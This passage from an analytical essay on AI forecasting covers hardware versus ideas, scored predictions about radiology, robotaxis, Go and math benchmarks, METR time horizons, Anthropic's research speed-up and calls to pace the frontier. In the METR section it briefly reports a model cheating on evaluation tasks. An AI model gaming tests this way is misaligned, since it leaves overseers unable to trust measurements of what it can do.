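Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test the effect of newer training text. They combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections of the same years. At $10^{19}$ operations, moving from the oldest text to the newest reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the oldest design to the newest reduced it by only 3.7. These gains overlap, as those from Karpathy's changes do. The two factors multiply to about 44, but Patel and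 Han report a combined gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on design was unimportant. They think its main value was that it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and stopping error signals from exploding or vanishing as networks grew. Measuring how much computation a technique saves on a small network can't capture that. If they are right, the remedies of 2010 would also score low on such a measure, although deep networks trained poorly without them.

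Ho now guesses that better algorithms and data together cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. His 2024 paper estimated a factor of about 3 per year for the first stage of training alone. He also suspects that much of what he and others had called algorithmic progress was really better data, or a few ideas that helped more as computers grew. These figures come from language models after 2012, so they don't directly measure what was missing in 1990. But they make the distinction between a shortage of computing power and a shortage of ideas less clear, because the value of an idea can depend on how much computing power is available.

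### Experiments that could settle the question

A larger version of Karpathy's table would answer much of this. Researchers would choose a task such as ImageNet and train networks with the techniques of, say, 1989, 1998, 2006, 2012 and 2026. They would combine each set of techniques with several amounts of data, and with the computing power that a well-funded laboratory could have bought in each of those years. They would need to tune every combination equally carefully, since poor tuning would make the older techniques look worse than they are. They could then identify the earliest year in which each level of performance was possible, and whether the shortage of computing power, data or technique would have had to end first.

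The field mainly lacked ideas and data if modern technique could have reached the 2012 result on the computing power of 1998, and mainly lacked computers if no technique could have reached it on the computing power available before about 2008. The measurement by Hernandez and Brown points to a date in between. The corresponding experiment for today's models would compare old and new techniques at several large amounts of computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves this for future work, because hardly anyone has trained otherwise similar frontier models at very different scales. Such runs are expensive, and the companies that could afford them rarely publish the results.

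These experiments would show what was possible in a given year, but not whether people could have discovered it then. Testing Gwern's claim about trial and error would require knowing how many failures came before each successful technique and how large a computer each attempt needed. Old laboratory records might give rough numbers. It would be quicker to have AI systems search for better training methods using only the computing power available in 1990, but the training data of today's systems already describes the rectified linear unit, so they would not be discovering it from scratch.

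## How dated forecasts have fared since deep learning took over

Unlike the enthusiasts of 1988, people forecasting AI after 2012 knew that deep learning worked and could see the graphics cards, data and techniques that had been missing. Many still got their dates wrong, some too early and some too late. A forecast counts as too early here if its date passed before the event happened, and as too late if the event happened before that date.

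### Radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outdo them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Sutton and Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning had just become known for classifying images, and radiologists interpret images.

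The five-year date passed in 2021 and the ten-year limit in 2026, and radiologists are doing very well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them by then, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, not the technicians who operate the scanners.

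Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). This narrower forecast is harder to score. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu thinks radiologists still have to understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. So AI has taken over part of the reading, roughly when Hinton expected, but it has not replaced radiologists.

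Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. Training a radiologist takes most of a decade, so students who followed the advice would be missing from hospitals now.

### Driverless cars

Neural-network driving dates back to the boom of the 1980s. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon described ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units that had learned by backpropagation to steer a van. ALVINN drove the van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus at about half a metre per second.

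After 2012, companies began promising driverless cars for about 2020. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Human drivers still provide most of Lyft's rides. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

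However, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, opened a service without drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The forecasts that failed were about how widely driverless cars would be used. A prediction only that paying passengers would ride in them somewhere by 2020 would have been right.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the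 end of November it had also issued two safety recalls.

Part of the delay comes from how long it takes to show that a car is safe. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without killing anyone. To be 95% confident that its death rate is below some rate $r$, one needs

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

With $r$ at 1.2 per 100 million, $n$ is 250 million miles. Waymo had driven only about that far by the middle of 2026. Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Faster computers speed up almost every part of raising a test score, but they do little to speed up the collection of this kind of evidence.

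### Go and mathematics

Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that a machine would beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years," and added that he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016), others had also expected such a win to be at least a decade away. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

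Coulom's program used only part of AlphaGo's method, though. It chose moves by playing out many random games, and AlphaGo combined that kind of search with deep networks that judged positions and suggested moves. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also predicted about ten years, but in 2007, so he was right to within a year or two. Like Legg in 2009, he was less accurate about the technique, since he expected Deep Blue's style of search to succeed and doubted that random play-outs would matter much.

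The forecasts about mathematics are a fairer test, because by then everyone knew which method would be used. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 52% by the middle of 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model nearly reached that in June 2022, three years early, with a score of 50.3%. Google had trained a language model on more mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common of many answers. These were additions to the existing method, yet the forecasters had allowed far too much time for them. Steinhardt says in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that progress was much faster than predicted, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had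 also underestimated it.

AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, surprised people even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) for predictions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

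*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records two forecasts of the same event. Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave it less than 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but a 16% probability still implies failure about five times in six. A year later several systems got perfect scores.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has much harder problems. When Epoch AI added its most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected about 80% on the three easier tiers by the end of the year. She gave no separate number for Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score on the hardest problems was therefore higher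 than her forecast for the easier ones, with three months of the year left.

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened | Error | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI outdoes radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Radiologists still in demand in 2026 | More than 5 years too early, from the first date | The job involves more than reading images, and people must check the AI |
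| Zimmer, 2016: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Not yet, in late 2026 | More than 5 years too early | Rare situations, safety evidence, permission |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Small supervised service from June 2025 | At least 5 years too early | The same |
| Hsu, 2007: world-class Go program | About 2017 | 2015–16 | 1 or 2 years too late | A different kind of search worked |
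| Coulom, 2014: program beats a top Go player | About 2024 | 2016 | About 8 years too late | Deep networks joined the search |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 52% on MATH | Mid-2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | 3 years too late | Better training text and worked steps |
| Superforecasters and specialists, 2022: Olympiad gold | 2.3% and 8.6% by 2025 | July 2025 | Odds too low | Fast gains in step-by-step reasoning |
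| Cotra, January 2026: about 80% on easier FrontierMath tiers | End of 2026 | 97.6% on the hardest tier by September | A few months too late, at least | Mathematics improved faster than her general index of progress |

### Tests run late and the physical world runs early

The forecasts in the table that predicted too early a date are about hospitals and roads, and those that predicted too late a date are about games and tests. A plausible reason is that a benchmark is a fixed list of questions that a computer can mark, and developers can train towards it as much as they like. A product in a hospital or on a road must also handle rare cases and satisfy regulators, insurers and customers. Someone who is impressed by the method and forgets these other requirements will predict too early a date.

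But the forecasters differ as much as the subjects do. Hinton was an enthusiast, Zimmer and Musk had something to sell, and Coulom and the superforecasters had little to gain from an early date. The pattern could instead arise because promoters are too optimistic and outsiders too cautious. To separate the two explanations, we need forecasts of both kinds of event from the same people.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts made on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Open Philanthropy had paid for 111 questions, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The same forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Across all the questions together, there was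 no bias. This supports the idea that test scores outpace everything else, but none of these categories covers machines used on roads or in clinics. Prieto also points out that the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that do little AI work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament offers a better comparison, though it comes from green technology rather than AI. Participants were too cautious about AI tests and too hopeful about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the climate specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. So people who weren't selling anything also expected heavy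 equipment to advance sooner than it did.

Several results go against the explanation. In late 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, mostly people early in their careers who expected powerful AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
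| FrontierMath, three easier tiers | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, expert solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters expected progress on SWE-bench Verified to come sooner than it did, although they supposedly underestimate progress on this kind of test. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too early. It predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, as its creators acknowledge in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

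Revenue is a bigger problem for the explanation, since it measures what people will pay to use AI in the real world, and the forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the gap comes from an out-of-date starting figure. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but it was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. However, many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra also overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue, which she noted was the reverse of the usual pattern.

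Games are also an exception to this pattern. Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. As the pattern would suggest, AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics. But it had also moved more slowly than they expected in games. They gave even odds that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds by 2020 and 90% odds by 2022, and Levermore found no public evidence by early 2023 that it had. Perhaps no rich laboratory cared enough about Angry Birds to try. If so, progress on a test depends on how much developers want to pass it as well as on how easy it is to mark.

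A narrower version of the explanation still holds. Forecasts about physical machines and licensed professions have tended to be too early, while forecasts of software spending have not, because a company can buy a subscription without a regulator's approval. Within AI, though, the evidence for this comes mainly from radiology and driverless cars. The tendency to expect benchmark scores later than they are reached is also weaker than it was in 2022, since forecasters in 2024 were close on most of them.

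Forecasters may again be underestimating AI progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra scored the ten task forecasts she had made in January and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

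### How typical the famous misses are

Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous because it was so wrong. The cases in the first table are examples of what can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts fail or by how much on average. That requires scoring a whole batch of forecasts, including the dull ones that came true.

Levermore's batch of 32 looks quite respectable. The researchers of 2016 expected about nine of the milestones by early 2023, by his estimate, and ten had happened. He also gave them a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p$ that a forecaster gave each event and the outcome $o$, with $o$ equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

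$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore then recalculated their score with all their dates shifted. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Both scores are worse than that of someone who always answered 50%.

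This is the best available check on correcting today's forecasts by the 4.4-fold delay of the neural-network revival. If we had multiplied the waits forecast in 2016 by 4.4, none of the 32 milestones would have been given even odds of happening by 2023. The check covers only six and a half years and relies on Levermore's own judgement of what counts as success, but the correction would have made these forecasts much worse.

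Forecasts can be accurate in total but far off on individual questions. The same researchers gave 2066 as the year by which AI had an even chance of generating and proving top mathematical theorems. The machine-assisted proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis came 40 years earlier, although a person had chosen the problem.

Other scorecards are also mixed. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best when he extended numerical trends and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was hot. People's hopes for neural networks in 1986 had roughly the same basis as those weaker forecasts.

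Extending trends also worked well in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025. On average, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities, which favors both rules. On four AI questions, including those on MATH and the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

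People who expect AI to move very fast have overestimated its speed, though not by much. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the measurable parts of *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August its estimate was 70 to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). At that speed, two years of predicted progress takes between 2.2 and 2.9 years. The project is grading its own work and chose which measures to include, but it published its misses as well as its hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside reader, assesses *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge. The wrong one was that models with freely available weights would fade away.

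### Whether human-level AI is more like a test or a job

Human-level AI is an ability, so a laboratory could have it before any customer did, without needing a licence, a vehicle or a hospital's approval. The richest companies in the industry are also trying as hard as they can to build it. In these ways it resembles a benchmark. If that is the right comparison, forecasts are more likely to be too late than too early, and the experience with MATH and the Olympiad would be evidence against the confident view that human-level AI is decades away.

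But it has to cover nearly all cognitive work, which makes it resemble a job. A radiologist's work includes many tasks besides the one AI learned first, and cognitive work as a whole includes far more. The date depends on when AI can do the last of them. Some take weeks, involve other people and have no answer a computer can check. In August 2026 Cotra thought AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, because it would lack the reliability and judgement, even though it was solving open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI likewise warns that the research tasks in RE-Bench are much tidier than real research, so a high score doesn't mean AI can take over the work. If the job is the better comparison, a forecaster who extends the curve of test scores will name too early a date, as Hinton did.

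The job comparison seems closer for human-level AI as defined here, since that requires so many different abilities. It is much weaker for milestones that are nearly all software, such as AI that can do most AI research, because the work is digital and the laboratories can be the first to use the AI themselves. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI that can do most AI research to arrive sooner than present odds suggest, and human-level AI to arrive later.

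Surveys are little help in choosing, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years when asked for a date, but a 30% chance when asked how likely it was within 40 years. Their median date for AI that could do everything was 2056, ten years before their date for AI that could prove and generate top theorems, even though AI that could do everything would have to be able to do that too.

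We also can't simply trust whoever has been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks. Its participants also gave odds on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters said 1% and the specialists 9%, almost the same odds they had given for an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

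## What today's forecasts measure that those of 1988 could not

In 1988 the DARPA panels could project hardware speed, but they had no record of neural networks improving as computers got faster. Each demonstration tackled a different problem, so they had no trend to extend. Forecasters now have test results from a long series of models. They also have scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

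| | 1988 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method in hand | Backpropagation, tested mainly on small networks | Deep learning with attention, pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| Hardware trend | Speed doubling about every 18 months | Speed for a fixed budget doubling about every 16 months since 1988 |
| Performance trend | None | Test scores and task lengths for successive models since 2019 |
| Training requirement | Unknown; Hinton's cube rule of 1989 proved far too high for large networks | Predictable for a given error, unknown for human-level AI |
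| Money | $33 million from DARPA over 17 months | $30.4 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 |
| Systems in use | 4 of the 77 projects the panels surveyed | Language models that write software, prove theorems and do part of their makers' research |

The money row compares a grant with sales because customers now pay for much of the work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

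The performance trend is the most important difference for a forecaster. But the forecaster must also specify how far along the trend the target lies, and the trend doesn't provide that.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the networks of the 1980s used as a squashing function, to each model's successes and failures:

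$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b(\log t-\log h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $b$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result measures how difficult the tasks are. When a model succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person.

Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in March 2026 that this length had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The best model in January managed about five hours, and she had guessed that the best in December would manage about 24. Within weeks of her forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and by May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Mythos Preview as able to work for at least 16 hours, which is the misreading that METR warns against.

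Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five METR tasks, out of 228, that take people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating created even more uncertainty in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

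The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) has suggested that noise in those times may inflate the results of the best models, and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%.

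In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from this easier range.

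To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what task length counts as full automation. The dates below start from a task length of 16 hours in May 2026. One column assumes that this length doubles every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 through 2025, and the other assumes four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

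| Task length that counts as full automation | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three working years | early 2029 | spring 2031 |
| Ten working years | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

METR measured the starting point and the pace, within the limits described above, but the task lengths in the left-hand column are pure judgement. As in Moravec's formula, the date depends on the logarithm of the value chosen, so a wrong choice shifts it relatively little. Requiring three-year tasks instead of one-year tasks delays the date by six months to a year.

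However, there may be no right task length to choose. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's trend to predict when AI would take over all coding at a leading company. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to that milestone.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI than the trend implies, and 41 times shorter inside Google. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or a delay of 20 to 35 months, but Naam thinks the gap is growing. His benchmark figures are extrapolations, though, so part of the gap may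 come from extending METR's trend past the point where its measurements are reliable.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. This failure matters because designing a good test takes judgement similar to what AI research requires. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

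### The speed-up at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (April 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought it forward to mid-2028. One reason was a decision, based on judgement, to cut the required task length from three years to one.

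The biggest revision came in November 2026, after METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

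Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than human-level AI, which would have to arrive at least as early. The forecast combines measurements, guesses and assumptions:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast | Measured on benchmarks |
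| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's guess |
| Speed-up due to AI alone | 1.7 times | Calculated from the two figures above |
| Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 to mid-2028 | Extrapolated, with a different date from each method |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Modelled and judged |

Even the measured speedup depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup factor, but other reasonable analyses of the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

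The next step is roughly

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

If we used the figure of 1.4 for all developers and attributed only half of the acceleration to AI, the answer would be 1.2. Outsiders can't easily choose between such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

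Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that much of the speed-up may come from extra computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more machines. In a model Tadepalli borrows, doubling the growth of experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

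Tadepalli also doubts what researchers report about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the true figure were even 7, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that current models make each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

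That is probably too low, because the question leaves out any help GPT-5.2 was already giving. But the gap between 12 and 1.3 shows how weak self-reports are as evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about risk.

The dates in the fourth row come from several methods. Extending researchers' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. The earliest median, February 2027, comes from the project's own simulation, after Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026.

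In August, even the most aggressive version of that simulation had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Seeing something so unlikely under the model is evidence that its fastest runs are right, but also that the model is wrong. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in the model, and thought this speed-up had a 25% chance of happening if the model was wrong. Seeing it should lower their confidence to 59%. Lifland and colleagues look for what their model got wrong, but say they reached no strong conclusions.

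Most of the methods also draw on data about Anthropic from the same few months, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody could have made such an estimate in 1988, when no neural network did any of the panels' research. But the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so AI systems were judging the work of AI systems.

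Two points also don't determine the shape of the curve. If we take the February figure as 1%, a straight line through both points reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI has automated, and their extrapolation puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

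The last few percent matter most for the speed of research. Suppose the share measures the time people would have needed, AI does its part instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. If AI does a share $a$ of the work, research becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as fast. For 26%, that is only 1.35 times. It rises to 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Reality is less tidy, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, and experiments still take time on the machines. But a share that climbs quickly to 80% and then stalls would have a very different effect from one that continues to 99%, and the first two points on the curve can't tell them apart.

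### Prerequisites without a trend

No one has measured what level on any of these trends would amount to human-level AI. All of the forecasts above depend on AI first mastering AI research, which has large amounts of digital data and many results that a computer can check. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that masters this research to master other expert work soon afterwards. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect a long wait for human-level AI mostly think the delay will come later, in fields where someone must first collect data from the world, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

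Computing power also has to keep growing, which takes money. If the $30.4 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2025 grew eightfold every year, it would reach about $1.9 trillion by the end of 2027 and $16 trillion by the end of 2028. A year later it would roughly equal world economic output. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within about three years. Even before the latest surge in revenue, the AI Futures Project expected growth in training computation to slow. The slowdown hardly affects a forecast for 2027, but if the early dates pass, forecasters can't assume the same pace for later ones.

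There may also be prerequisites that nobody has listed, just as the DARPA panels of 1988 did not know that neural networks would need something like ImageNet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further, but this is evidence only about the bottlenecks METR knew to look for.

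### Slowing down on purpose

In 1988 the people who forecast rapid progress wanted to speed it up, and the DARPA panels used their forecast to ask for money. Many of those who forecast rapid progress in 2026 want to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sutskever is among those quoted in support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

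A deliberate slowdown could delay human-level AI in a way that price trends don't capture. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, their overall probability should be 38%.

The steps taken so far are small. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models this as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

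Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's modelling suggests that, if the wait stayed in place throughout, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

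Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, finding that 14-day waits would delay it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Both analyses give modest delays because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

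These measures would not add up to a wait of close to 26 years. An international pause could last for years, but it would depend on a political agreement between governments, which we can't predict from a trend in AI performance.

### Whether the problem of 1986 has gone

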